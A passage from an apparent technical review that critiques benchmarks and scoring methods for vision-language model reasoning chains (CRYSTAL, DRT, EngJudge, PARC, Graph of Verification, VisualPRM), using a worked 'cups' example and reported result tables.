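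A model's step can match a reference step if their similarity is at least 0.35. The program pairs the most similar steps first, and each step can belong to only one pair. As in MIRAGE, precision is the share of the model's steps that match, and recall is the share of the reference steps that match. Match F1 is the average F1 over all questions.

The score for order uses the longest increasing subsequence (LIS). Each matched step gets a number for its place in the reference, and the numbers are listed in the order the model wrote the steps. The LIS is what remains after deleting as few numbers as possible so that the rest increase from left to right. Variant C of the cups chain has the order 1, 2, 5, 3, 4. Deleting the 5 leaves 1, 2, 3, 4, so the LIS has length 4.

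LIS ratio = length of the LIS / matched steps

Ordered Match F1 = F1 × (0.7 + 0.3 × LIS ratio)

The program applies the second formula to each question and averages the results. If all five steps match, variant C has an F1 of 1 and a LIS ratio of 0.8, so it scores 0.94. Order affects the score only modestly. Even the fully reversed chain 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 has a LIS ratio of 0.2 and scores 0.76.

### What the models scored

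Barrios and Jin tested 20 models from 2025 or earlier. The table shows eight of them.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Steps written | Precision | Recall | Match F1 | LIS ratio | Ordered F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 55.6 | 7.6 | 0.978 | 0.669 | 0.773 | 0.560 | 0.670 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 49.2 | 10.6 | 0.819 | 0.704 | 0.718 | 0.581 | 0.617 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.0 | 17.1 | 0.701 | 0.765 | 0.673 | 0.584 | 0.579 |
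| Qwen3-VL-8B | 57.7 | 7.4 | 0.827 | 0.590 | 0.659 | 0.624 | 0.572 |
| GPT-5 | 58.0 | 5.3 | 0.925 | 0.479 | 0.612 | 0.636 | 0.539 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 24.7 | 3.9 | 0.961 | 0.370 | 0.512 | 0.675 | 0.459 |
| InternVL3.5-1B | 30.1 | 2.5 | 0.616 | 0.243 | 0.330 | 0.807 | 0.297 |
| MiniCPM-V 2.6 | 25.5 | 1.3 | 0.709 | 0.134 | 0.215 | 0.854 | 0.186 |

GPT-5 answered the most questions correctly, but GPT-5-mini had a much higher Match F1, largely because it wrote more steps. MIRAGE similarly penalized o1's short chains.

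Precision was higher than recall for 19 of the 20 models. Barrios and Jin call this "cherry-picking", meaning models state a few safe steps and omit the rest. But the difference mostly reflects chain length. Precision and recall divide the same number of matches by different totals, so precision is higher whenever a chain has at least one match and fewer steps than its reference. On average, 19 models wrote fewer than 11.6 steps. The exception, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote 17.1.

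The instructions encourage this difference in length. The printed prompt for the reference writers gives 15–20 items as typical, whereas the tested models had to include enough steps "to make the answer evident without filler". A chain may therefore be short only because the model followed its instructions.

Some reference steps are also close to filler. One puzzle asks where a girl ends up after a series of left and right turns. The paper prints ten of the puzzle's twelve reference steps, and all ten repeat the question or describe its format rather than the picture. The reference chain for a chart question includes checking the count against "the expected answer value", which a model cannot do without seeing the answer.

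Apart from ties, Ordered Match F1 ranks all 20 models in the same order as Match F1. The penalty for order lowers every model's score by a similar share, between about 10% and 14%.

### Do strong models scramble their steps?

Barrios and Jin conclude that "no model preserves coherent reasoning order" because none of the three models with a Match F1 above 0.66 has a LIS ratio above 0.6. Qwen3-VL-8B, which misses the Match F1 cut-off by 0.001, has a LIS ratio of 0.624.

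A bigger problem is that a chain can have a low LIS ratio even when its steps are in order. The table shows what happens to the cups chain if every step matches.

| Order of the steps | Respects the dependencies? | LIS ratio | Ordered Match F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| C: 1, 2, 5, 3, 4 | No | 0.8 | 0.94 |
| D: 3, 2, 1, 4, 5 | Yes | 0.6 | 0.88 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3, 5 | Yes | 0.6 | 0.88 |

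Variant D has no faults but scores lower than variant C, as it did with MontageLie's measure. Ordered Match F1 gives full credit to only one of the eight orders that satisfy the dependencies. The other seven have LIS ratios of 0.8 or 0.6, while eleven orders that violate the dependencies have a ratio of 0.8.

The ratio also needs a chance baseline, because even randomly ordered steps contain some increasing sequence. Barrios and Jin do not give one, so the baseline here is a separate calculation. It uses *A003316*, an entry in the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) that lists the total length of the LIS over all orders of n items. For five items, the total is 335. Dividing by the 120 possible orders gives an average length of 2.79, and dividing by five gives a ratio of 0.56. Five matched steps in random order would therefore average about the same ratio as GPT-5-mini's 0.560.

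That comparison is unfair to GPT-5-mini, which usually matched more than five steps. The ratio expected by chance falls as more steps match, from 0.75 for two steps to 0.43 for ten. The next table gives a range for the average number of matched steps. Each range covers two estimates, rounded to whole steps: precision times the number of steps written, and recall times 11.6.

| Model | Reported LIS ratio | Matched steps (estimate) | LIS ratio by chance |
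|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.636 | 5–6 | 0.52–0.56 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.560 | 7–8 | 0.47–0.50 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.581 | 8–9 | 0.45–0.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.584 | 9–12 | 0.40–0.45 |
| InternVL3.5-1B | 0.807 | 2–3 | 0.67–0.75 |

All five models do better than chance, though the true baselines are probably slightly higher because the number of matched steps varies between questions. If a model matches three steps on half the questions and seven on the other half, its chance ratio is 0.58, compared with 0.56 if it matched five on every question.

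The baseline also changes the comparison between models. GPT-5 has a higher LIS ratio than Gemini 2.5 Flash, but Gemini's is further above chance. Most or all of the gap between InternVL3.5-1B and GPT-5-mini could come from a difference in the number of matched steps. Barrios and Jin recognise that a chain with two or three matched steps gets a high ratio too easily, so they multiply F1 by the ratio. This lowers the scores of short chains but does not correct the ratio for chance.

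A perfectly ordered chain can also have a LIS ratio far below 1. One CRYSTAL question asks which way a dog is travelling. The reference lists five observations, including the direction of the dog's head and the position of its leash, and then concludes that the dog is moving from left to right. The observations can come in any order. Suppose a model lists seven such observations in random order and then states its conclusion, and all eight steps match. Its expected LIS ratio is 0.558, almost the same as GPT-5-mini's 0.560. GPT-5-mini's ratio is therefore not evidence that its chains are badly ordered, though this comparison doesn't show that they are well ordered.

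Barrios and Jin also tried Kendall's tau, rescaled to give the share of step pairs in the same order as the reference. This measure is easier to interpret because random orders average 0.5 for any chain of two or more steps. GPT-5-mini scored 0.586, while the imaginary model with seven observations would average 0.625, so GPT-5-mini's order may be somewhat worse than harmless reordering would explain. Barrios and Jin chose the LIS ratio because it separated GPT-5-mini more clearly from InternVL3.5-1B, but much of that extra separation probably comes from the chance baseline.

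The test prompt does not require a logical order either. It instructs the model to analyse the image silently, keep its internal reasoning hidden, and return a list of facts and inferences that a reader can check. A model could reasonably list this evidence in any order, and the list may also differ from the steps the model used to find the answer.

### When two sentences count as a match

The similarity threshold of 0.35 is low. To test it, Barrios and Jin showed an annotator 100 pairs of model steps and reference steps, without revealing the program's results. The annotator and the program agreed on 84 pairs. In the other 16, the program counted a match and the annotator did not.

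| Similarity | Pairs | Program's verdict | Pairs the annotator accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.35 | 47 | No match | 0 |
| 0.35–0.50 | 19 | Match | 13 |
| 0.50–0.70 | 25 | Match | 16 |
| 0.70 or more | 9 | Match | 8 |

The program never matches pairs that score below 0.35, so the lack of false matches there, which Barrios and Jin stress, was guaranteed. The 47 pairs do show that the program missed no genuine matches in this sample. It is more worrying that the annotator rejected 16 of the 53 pairs the program accepted, or 30%. The rate in ordinary use may be lower, because the sample deliberately included many borderline pairs and the program normally picks the most similar pairs first.

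Raising the threshold would not solve the problem. At 0.50, 10 of 34 accepted pairs would still be wrong. At 0.70, only 1 of 9 accepted pairs would be wrong, but the program would miss 29 of the 37 genuine matches.

The reason given for choosing this similarity model is also weak. The model produced a higher average Match F1 than three alternatives, but a more lenient matcher would do that too. The ranking of the evaluated models stayed the same with all four similarity models and five thresholds, which makes comparisons between the evaluated models more reassuring. But a stable ranking does not show that the matched steps are true, because all the similarity models might give higher scores to longer chains on the right topic.

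Several results suggest that the program often matches steps by topic rather than by facts. LLaVA-v1.6-7B answered only a quarter of the questions correctly but had a precision of 0.961. In a geometry example, MiniCPM-V 2.6 assumed that a triangle with two equal sides was equilateral, brought in an irrelevant regular hexagon and gave an angle of 60° instead of 90°. All three of its steps matched the reference, so its precision was 1.

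In another example, Gemma3-12B misread the 2007 value on a chart of national savings and gave the average as 9.5% instead of 6.294%. Six of its eight steps matched the six reference steps, for a precision of 0.75. Barrios and Jin say that precision detected the two errors. But a faultless eight-step chain would also have had a precision of 0.75, because at most six of its steps can match a six-step reference.

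In the cups example, "there are six cups" could therefore match "there are five cups". The table compares an ideal matcher with one that ignores such differences. Variant D's step 3 is assumed to match despite its slight rewording.

| Chain | Ordered Match F1, ideal matcher | Ordered Match F1, topic matcher |
|---|---|---|
| A: miscount at the start | 0.40 | 1 |
| B: wrong inference | 0.80 | 1 |
| C: conclusion too early | 0.94 | 0.94 |
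| D: harmless reordering | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Lucky chain | 0.40 | 1 |

With the topic matcher, every chain that contains a false statement scores higher than the two that are entirely true. False matches can also affect the order score. If the program pairs "two are blue" with "two stand upright", it treats a step near the start as if it belonged at the end.

Barrios and Jin also trained two small models with a reward for correct answers and matching steps, which raised the accuracy of InternVL3.5-4B from 37.6% to 45.8% and its Match F1 from 0.432 to 0.833. The reward matched steps by comparing words instead of vectors, and it did not always improve the reasoning. Before training, Qwen2.5-VL-3B correctly calculated the area of a rectangle around a circle as 200. After training, it answered 100, although all six of its steps matched the reference. It wrote steps such as "Identify the radius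 of the circle", which names a task without stating a result.

### Correct solutions that the reference does not contain

A reference chain describes one way to reach the answer, and a model may find another. One CRYSTAL problem asks for a comparison of the shaded areas in three equally large squares, each shaded differently. Qwen3-VL-32B calculated each area as a quarter of the square and correctly concluded that they are equal. The reference has 31 steps, including proofs that certain triangles are congruent. All six of the model's steps matched steps in the reference, but its recall was only 0.194 and its F1 was 0.324.

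This looks like a short and adequate solution, because the model doesn't need to prove congruence to show that the areas are equal. Barrios and Jin instead describe it as cherry-picking that hides failures of reasoning. Gemma3-12B's wrong answer about national savings had an F1 of 0.857, more than twice that of this solution.

CRYSTAL acknowledges that its references may not include every valid path. It also notes that Gemini 2.5 Flash reached a recall of 0.765, which shows that models can cover most of the reference steps. But a model can cover a reference step even when the step is unnecessary, and Gemini wrote 17.1 steps per question to reach that recall.

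### Counting hallucinated steps: DRT

A judge model can recognise a different solution more easily than a similarity threshold can. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DRT*, use one in a training method that they described in September 2026. DRT (Dense Reasoning Trace) teaches a VLM to write short chains that list visual observations before deductions. During training, a text-only judge called Qwen3-235B receives the question, a reference chain and the VLM's chain. It counts four things:

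- **Matched steps** are reference steps whose main inference or result the VLM reproduced, even if it merged or split them.
- **Effective steps** are distinct steps that help to solve the problem, even if the VLM divides the work differently from the reference.
- **Exploratory steps** are valid extra work, such as checking a result or ruling out an alternative.
- **Hallucinated steps** are matched steps that depend on invented values, unsupported assumptions or claims about the image that have no basis.

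CRYSTAL's F1 combines missing steps and unmatched steps into one number, whereas Xu and colleagues count hallucinations separately. They then reduce the main part of the training reward:

reduced reward = reward × (1 − 0.5 × hallucinated steps / matched steps)

If two of four matched steps contain hallucinations, the VLM loses a quarter of this reward.

Xu and colleagues also used GPT-5.1 to count steps in answers to 4,671 visual problems. They instructed it to credit a different line of reasoning if it supports the answer, so it should accept the calculation for the three squares. A VLM trained only to imitate short chains hallucinated in a larger share of its effective steps. Training with rewards for individual steps reduced that share considerably. However, GPT-5.1 also wrote and verified the reference chains for these problems, so any mistakes it tends to make could affect both the references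 and the evaluation.

The judges' prompts contain no image, so a judge can identify a misreading of the image only if it conflicts with the question or the reference. The evidence that the judges are accurate is also indirect, because Xu and colleagues compared them only with each other, not with people. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored the same chains as Qwen3-235B. Their rewards correlated with Qwen's at about 0.94, but the reward depends heavily on whether the final answer is correct. Their counts of hallucinated steps differed from Qwen's by 0.52 to 0.76 on average, which is a lot if a typical chain contains only one.

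Counting hallucinations only among matched steps could also penalize the wrong step in variant A. "There are six cups" does not reproduce the reference step, so the judge may leave it out of the count. "Removing the blue cups leaves four" uses the right subtraction with an invented number, so the judge may count it as both matched and hallucinated. The VLM would then lose reward for the error that followed from the miscount, but not for the miscount itself. To avoid this, a checker has to track which steps depend on which, and EngJudge scores chains by that dependence instead of by their sequence.

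## Tracing errors through a dependency graph: EngJudge

In a thermodynamics problem, a piston compresses the contents of a cylinder, and the diagram shows stops on the cylinder wall. A VLM overlooked the stops and treated the whole compression as constant-pressure. The volume stays constant once the piston reaches the stops, so the model's later calculations were wrong too. *Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?* (Wasiq, Tawseeq and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to illustrate errors in reading diagrams. Its scoring method, EngJudge, first scores each stage of a solution on its own, then lowers a stage's score if the stages it depends on are faulty.

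### Eight stages with fixed arrows

The accompanying benchmark, EngVQA, appeared in June 2026. It has 696 university-level problems with diagrams: 236 in thermodynamics, 171 in dynamics, 100 in mechanics of materials, 96 in heat and mass transfer and 93 in fluid mechanics. The prompt requires a model to write its solution in eight labelled stages:

1. Problem characterization (the type of problem and what to find)
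2. Assumptions
3. Visual interpretation (dimensions and conditions from the diagram)
4. Equation selection
5. Logical reasoning (the plan for the solution)
6. Algebraic accuracy (the derivation and the calculation)
7. Physical interpretation (what the result means)
8. Final answer

A judge model grades each stage in a separate call, comparing it with the correct solution. Every stage starts with 10 points and loses 2 for a minor error, 4 for a moderate one, 7 for a major one and 10 for a critical one, with a minimum of 0. Some errors also cap the score. For example, a stage containing an equation with mismatched units can score at most 2. The rule for a wrong governing equation is unclear, because the main text sets the score to 0 but an appendix sets the cap at 3.

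The result is the stage's own score, Y. EngJudge then works through the dependency graph. The parents of a stage are the stages with arrows pointing to it, and its propagated score S is:

S = Y × (mean of the parents' propagated scores / 10)

For instance, equation selection and logical reasoning are both parents of the algebra stage. If their propagated scores are 4 and 8, which average 6 out of 10, flawless algebra gets 10 × 0.6 = 6. A stage without parents keeps its own score.

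The arrows are the same for every problem. Wasiq and colleagues chose them after a pilot study of errors in three subjects, in which wrong equations and wrong arithmetic tended to occur together (correlations of 0.55 to 0.75). In one of their two descriptions of the graph, physical interpretation contributes to the final answer, but in the other they explain why there is no such arrow.

The final score starts from the average of the propagated scores. EngJudge subtracts 2 points for each missing stage, then reduces what remains if the solution leaves parts of the question unanswered, is too wordy or reaches a physically impossible result. Wordiness alone can remove up to half the score. Including these three checks, EngJudge calls the judge 11 times per solution.

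### Applying the formula to the miscount

In variant A of the cups chain, the model counts six cups instead of five and then subtracts correctly. Suppose the judge gives step 1 a score of 0 and every other step 10, since each is right given its inputs. Steps 1, 2 and 3 have no parents. Step 4 depends on steps 1 and 2, so it gets 10 × (0 + 10)/20 = 5. Step 5 depends on steps 3 and 4, so it gets 10 × (10 + 5)/20 = 7.5.

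The table compares this with three alternatives. Independent scoring ignores the arrows. A strict chain makes each step depend on the one before it. The fourth column keeps the graph but replaces the mean of the parents' scores with their minimum.

| Step | Independent | Graph, mean | Graph, minimum | Strict chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. There are six cups | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Two are blue | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
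| 3. One of the others lies on its side | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 4. Removing the blue cups leaves four | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 5. Three stand upright | 10 | 7.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 8.0 | 6.5 | 4.0 | 0 |

The strict chain gives no credit for steps 2 and 3, which are true and don't depend on the miscount. Independent scoring gives full marks to two false statements. Only the graph lowers the scores of exactly the steps that depend on the miscount.

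The size of the reduction is harder to defend. With the mean, step 5 scores 7.5 despite its wrong answer, which is higher than step 4, the step closer to the mistake. Each time the chain combines a result affected by the error with a correct one, the remaining penalty halves. One more such combination would raise the score to 8.75, so a wrong final answer in a long solution could score almost 10.

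### The mean or the minimum?

Mukherjee and colleagues define premises so that a step needs every one of them. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, similarly define a step's support as a smallest set of earlier steps that is enough to derive it. Under either definition, a step loses its support if one premise is false, however good the others are. Unlike the mean, the minimum reflects this, so it is the better rule for the cups chain.

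Probability leads to the same conclusion. If each score were the probability that its premise is true, the probability that all the premises are true could not be higher than the lowest score. The mean exceeds this limit whenever the scores differ. Even the minimum can be too high. If two independent premises each have an 80% chance of being true, the chance that both are true is only 64%.

The mean makes more sense than the minimum for EngJudge's stages, because a stage can contain several statements and a later stage may use only some of them. For example, a model might list four assumptions, one of them wrong but irrelevant to the equation it chooses. The minimum would pass on the full penalty for that assumption, while the mean reduces it. But the mean only roughly compensates for the coarse stages, and linking individual statements would be more accurate.

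Neither rule works when the premises are alternatives. Suppose a model counts five cups in a photograph and also reads "set of 5" on a box. Either observation alone would support the subtraction, so the maximum would be the right choice. Ordinary arrows do not show whether a step needs all of its premises or just one. Liu, Zhang and Lei avoid this ambiguity by drawing a single arrow from the whole set of necessary premises to the step.

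### Locating the mistake and measuring the damage

EngJudge's total doesn't separate the original mistake, which someone needs to find to repair a chain, from how much of the chain it undermines, which matters to anyone who wants to rely on it. The other versions of the cups chain show this.

| Chain | Original mistakes | Independent | Graph, mean | Graph, minimum | Strict chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
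| A: miscount at the start | 1 | 8.0 | 6.5 | 4.0 | 0 |
| B: wrong inference | 1 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Lucky chain | 2 | 6.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 0 |

Independent scoring gives A and B the same score because each contains one mistake. The graph gives A a lower score than B because two later steps depend on A's mistake, while no steps follow B's. Yet both chains end with the same wrong answer, and the lucky chain has the lowest graph score of the three even though its answer is right. "Damage" here means the amount of reasoning that has lost its support, not the effect on the answer.

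Reporting both scores for each step would distinguish steps to correct, which have a low own score, from steps to redo afterwards, which have a high own score but a low propagated score. Mukherjee and colleagues make a similar distinction by using a separate label for inherited errors. A valid step gets this label if even one of its premises is wrong, so the label is an all-or-nothing version of the minimum.

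In practice, unlike in the worked example, an earlier error can also lower the final answer's own score. The judge deducts 7 points if the final answer is more than 10% off the correct value, whatever the cause. "Three" instead of "two" is 50% off, so step 5 would have an own score of 3 instead of 10. Propagation would then penalize step 5 a second time for the same miscount, reducing its score to 2.25 and the average to 5.45.

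This probably happens in the real results too. Before propagation, the scores for algebra and for the final answer have a correlation of 0.69, which Wasiq and colleagues interpret as support for their graph. But if errors in the algebra have already lowered the final answer's own score, multiplying it by the algebra score counts them again.

EngJudge cannot test the order of steps because it prescribes that order. A more general graph checker could test it if it accepted only earlier steps as premises, as Mukherjee and colleagues do. Such a checker should flag the early conclusion in variant C and pass variant D.

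### Results for two models

Wasiq and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL-8B, with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as the main judge. They compared three ways of linking the stages. The averages leave out the deductions for missing stages and the checks on the whole solution.

| Links between stages | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (independent) | 7.19 | 5.18 |
| Dependency graph | 5.03 | 3.48 |
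| Strict chain | 4.29 | 2.93 |

Wasiq and colleagues call the graph's scores "balanced" because they lie between those of the other two rules, which is weak evidence. Propagation multiplies each score by a number between 0 and 1, so it can only lower the average. The figures show how strict each rule is. To find out which is most accurate, they would have to compare all three with marks from people who had not seen the automatic scores. All three rules rank the two models in the same order.

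Propagation has a large effect on the absolute score. When the judge scored all eight stages in a single call, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 8.00. Grading the stages separately lowered this to 7.19, propagation lowered it to 5.03, and the remaining deductions brought the final score to 2.87. Most of the drop comes from the formulas applied after the stages are scored. However, the size of each drop depends on the order in which the steps are applied, since propagation takes only 0.37 points off the single-call scores.

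The choice of judge matters even more. With Qwen3-VL-32B as the judge, Gemini's final score fell from 2.87 to 0.95 out of 10, and Qwen3-VL-8B's from 1.67 to 0.42. The ranking is the same, but the scores mean little unless the reader knows which model was the judge.

Each stage's own score is more useful for finding the source of errors. Both models scored highest on visual interpretation (8.72 for Gemini and 7.49 for Qwen) and lowest on algebra (4.34 and 2.30). By this judge's scores, calculation was a bigger problem than reading the diagrams.

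After propagation, Gemini's visual score drops to 5.81, because faults from earlier stages count against it. This seems wrong for most observations, since an earlier bad assumption about the flow doesn't make a correct reading of a pipe's diameter incorrect. For the same reason, perception steps in the cups graph have no parents.

### How closely people agreed

Nine engineering students each assessed solutions by Gemini 2.5 Flash to four randomly chosen problems. They gave 393 ratings, 285 for stages and 108 for the checks on whole solutions. Wasiq and colleagues report a correlation of 0.975 between automatic and human scores, and an average difference of 0.67 points out of 10.

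These numbers are less impressive than they look, because the students saw EngJudge's score and rated it on a five-point scale from "much too low" to "much too high" instead of assigning their own. Wasiq and colleagues then calculated the human score by adding 2, 1, 0, −1 or −2 to EngJudge's, so the two could never differ by more than 2 points.

If the automatic scores were spread evenly over the whole numbers from 0 to 10 and the students chose their verdicts at random, the method would still produce a correlation of about 0.92 and an average difference of 1.05 points. The students did better than that, but their correlation of 0.975 is not far above what random verdicts would give.

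The share of "about right" verdicts, 48.9%, is more informative. The students thought the score should be higher or lower in just over half the cases, even though seeing it first may have drawn them towards it. They had also marked each stage as correct or incorrect before seeing its score. Those marks would make a fairer test, but the reported correlation does not use them.

The students preferred the graph-based total to a plain average in two thirds of cases. Wasiq and colleagues describe this comparison as blind, but their screenshot captions suggest that the students knew which score was which. The students may also have preferred the graph-based total because it was stricter, rather than because it used this particular graph, and the comparison did not include the strict chain or the minimum.

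### Recovering the arrows from ordinary text

A more basic objection is that VLMs do not normally write in eight labelled stages, and do not always do so even when prompted. Without the deduction for missing stages, Qwen3-VL-8B's score rises from 1.67 to 2.01. Requiring the format also changes the reasoning that EngJudge is supposed to assess. To check an ordinary reasoning chain, a system has to infer from the text which steps depend on which.

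Mukherjee and colleagues have a language model do this in a method called PARC. The model receives the question, the steps so far and the next step, and lists the premises of that step. They tested it on written mathematics problems, including GSM8K (school level) and MATH (competition level). The table gives the recall and precision of the listed premises, in percent.

| Model | GSM8K recall | GSM8K precision | MATH recall | MATH precision |
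|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 97.6 | 81.3 | 96.8 | 69.8 |
| GPT-4o | 94.4 | 85.9 | 89.8 | 69.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 63.5 | 67.4 | 59.7 | 55.9 |

The larger models find most of the premises but also add many unnecessary ones. Mukherjee and colleagues consider recall more important than precision, because a single missing premise can make a sound step impossible to verify. Even a model with good recall can still miss parts of a graph. If it finds each arrow 90% of the time and its misses are independent, it finds all four arrows of the cups chain only 66% of the time.

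### Checking in the order of the graph

*Graph of Verification* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a graph to order the steps so that each comes after its premises. A language model then checks them one at a time in that order, stopping at the first error. A step passes only if it is correct and all its premises have passed.

They tested EngJudge only on text. In their first task, a program starts with up to eight four-digit numbers, adds each neighbouring pair and repeats this with the sums until one number is left. Eight numbers require 28 additions. About half of the solutions contained a sum with one wrong digit. The score, also called F1, combines the share of correct solutions accepted with the share of faulty ones in which the checker found the first error.

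With eight starting numbers, Qwen2.5-72B scored 98.1 when it checked one addition at a time and 49.5 when it checked the whole solution at once. But the method was given the graph's arrows and did not have to recover them. Each prompt also contained only the current addition, which already includes the two numbers to add. A set-based check would work just as well, provided it reported the errors in order. The experiment mainly shows that models check short calculations more reliably than long ones.

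The second task used ordinary written solutions from ProcessBench, in which people marked the first wrong step. Fang and colleagues treated each paragraph as a unit and supplied all the earlier paragraphs as its premises, instead of extracting arrows. The table gives F1 on the MATH problems.

| Checker model | Whole solution at once | PARC | Graph of Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.6 | 43.3 | 55.0 |
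| Qwen2.5-32B | 49.4 | 66.5 | 72.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 60.7 | 66.5 | 75.2 |

Checking paragraph by paragraph beat PARC, which tries to find the exact premises. Fang and colleagues took the PARC figures from a public reply by its creators and did not run it themselves, so differences in the set-up may explain part of the gap. Still, the result is a difficulty for efforts to recover graphs, because on ordinary text the best-performing structure kept the paragraphs in their original order and made every earlier paragraph available. They leave automatic extraction of graphs to future work.

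Their method also rejects correct solutions more often in some cases. On olympiad problems, Llama 3.3 70B found the first error in 57.0% of faulty solutions, up from 30.9% when it checked whole solutions. But it accepted only 64.6% of the correct solutions, down from 90.0%.

A checker that stops at the first error can locate that mistake but can't measure its effect on later steps, and it can miss other mistakes. In the lucky chain, it would stop at "six cups" and never reach the false claim that two cups have fallen. If the arrows showed the real dependencies between steps, it could continue checking every step that does not depend on the miscount.

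### How reliably models find the arrows

*Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (Liu, Fu and Wu, October 2026) tested graph construction directly, also using only text. Its questions require several facts from different paragraphs. One example is the question of when the mayor of a painter's birthplace took office, for which a model must find the birthplace, then the mayor, then the date. The main dataset, MuSiQue, supplied 2,417 questions with the correct sub-questions, answers and arrows.

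Nine models did three tasks. In the easiest, they received the sub-questions and their answers and only had to draw the arrows. In the next, they also had to answer the sub-questions. In the hardest, they received only the original question and the paragraphs, and had to build the whole graph. The table shows results for five of the models, in percent.

| Model | Arrows only: F1 | Arrows only: all correct | Whole graph: arrows recovered |
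|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.7 | 38.8 | 34.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.9 | 77.8 | 61.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 98.5 | 96.1 | 70.5 |
| GPT-5 | 98.6 | 96.7 | 80.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.4 | 98.6 | 89.0 |

The arrows-only task is closest to checking a chain, because the steps already exist, and the best models are almost perfect at it. But MuSiQue's steps are short, separate questions, whereas a free-form chain can put two inferences in one sentence or leave one out. The smallest model's result looks worse than it should, because the prompt contained an example graph that small models tended to copy. With a different prompt, Qwen3-8B improved from about 81% to about 92%.

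When the models had to build the whole graph, they did worse on longer questions. The share of arrows that Llama 3.1 70B recovered fell from 78.0% on two-step questions to 34.0% on four-step ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's share fell only from 92.0% to 81.4%. Graphs in which separate branches meet, as they do at steps 4 and 5 of the cups chain, were also harder. Qwen3-32B recovered 78.0% of the arrows in graphs without such a meeting point and 45.4% in graphs with one.

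Correct arrows also do not guarantee correct steps. In the middle task, GPT-5 had an F1 of 98.1% for arrows but a word-overlap F1 of only 46.8% for its answers to the sub-questions. A checker therefore has to test the arrows and the content of the steps separately.

### What a wrong arrow does to the verdict

The next table shows how one wrong arrow changes the score of variant A. The steps' own scores stay as before.

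| Arrows in the graph | Average with the mean | Average with the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| All four correct | 6.5 | 4.0 |
| Arrow from 1 to 4 missing | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Extra arrow from 1 to 3 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Arrow from 1 to 5 instead of 4 to 5 | 6.0 | 4.0 |

The missing arrow disconnects the miscount from everything after it, so the score is the same as with independent scoring. The judge may also report a new mistake in the subtraction if it is given "removing the blue cups leaves four" with only "two are blue" as a premise. The extra arrow makes a true observation about the fallen cup look like an inherited error.

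The last row imitates the most common fault in Llama 3.1 70B's graphs. In 19.2% of them, the main error was replacing a proper arrow with a shortcut, often straight to the final question. The shortcut barely changes the score of variant A, because step 5 still connects to the miscount. But if the mistake were in the subtraction at step 4, the shortcut would bypass it and step 5 would look sound.

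Liu and colleagues measured the effect of wrong arrows on a related task, which is to estimate how likely an answer is to be correct. Their method samples ten answers to each sub-question for each combination of answers to its parents, then combines the frequencies along the arrows. They compared correct arrows with those drawn by Llama 3.1 70B on the 446 questions where its graph was usable but not exactly right. With the model's arrows, the F1 of the answers fell from 65.7% to 59.9%, and the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones fell from 75.5% to 73.8%.

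That is a moderate loss, and it affects less than a fifth of the questions. With correct arrows, the same method also helped locate errors. When the final answer was wrong, the least certain intermediate step was the original mistake in 70.0% of cases, but most of these graphs are small, so a guess would often be right too.

Repeated extraction might remove some wrong arrows. In *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) sample five text-only chains for the same problem, have a language model turn each into a graph, and keep only arrows whose average weight is at least 0.3. This excludes any arrow that appears in only one chain, because its average weight is at most 0.2. They then use the merged graph to write a better chain. A checker could instead extract the arrows of a single chain several times, though this would not remove errors that the model makes every time.

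None of these extraction tests included images, which add another difficulty. The vision-language model may have derived "three stand upright" from steps 3 and 4, or it may have read the number off the photograph. A language model that sees only the text will probably draw the arrows in both cases. If the vision-language model miscounted the cups in the photograph, following the arrows would wrongly trace the mistake to step 1, and only an experiment that changes step 1 could reveal this.

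## Training a model to score steps: VisualPRM and VisualProcessBench

Most of the checkers described so far prompt a general-purpose model to judge a chain, but developers can also train a model for the task. A process reward model (PRM) receives the image, the question and the chain up to a given step, and outputs a score for that step, whereas an outcome reward model gives one score to the whole answer. A PRM doesn't need a dependency graph, and once trained, it doesn't need a reference chain like CRYSTAL's either.

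Training a PRM takes far more labelled steps than people can easily produce. In *VisualPRM*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) generated the labels automatically and used them to train an 8-billion-parameter model. They also built VisualProcessBench, a human-labelled test set. A peer-reviewed version appeared as *VisualPRM400K* (2026), named after the training data.

### Labels from sampled continuations

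The labelling has three stages:

1. **Writing:** InternVL2.5 models write four chains for each question, and a program divides each chain into at most 12 steps.
2. **Continuing:** For each step, a model receives the chain up to and including that step and finishes it 16 times.
3. **Counting:** A program counts how many of the 16 continuations reach the right answer. The step counts as correct if at least one does.

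The resulting dataset has about 400,000 chains with 2 million labelled steps, of which about 10% count as incorrect. At four chains per question, that implies roughly 100,000 questions. VisualPRM learns to answer "+" or "−" after each step, and a step's score is the probability the model gives to "+".

These labels measure whether the model can still reach the right answer from a given step, not whether that step is true. The table applies the method to variant A of the cups chain, in which the model miscounts five cups as six. The numbers of successful continuations are invented.

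| Step | True? | No continuation recounts | A few continuations recount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. There are six cups | No | 0 of 16: incorrect | 2 of 16: correct |
| 2. Two are blue | Yes | 0 of 16: incorrect | 2 of 16: correct |
| 3. One of the others lies on its side | Yes | 0 of 16: incorrect | 1 of 16: correct |
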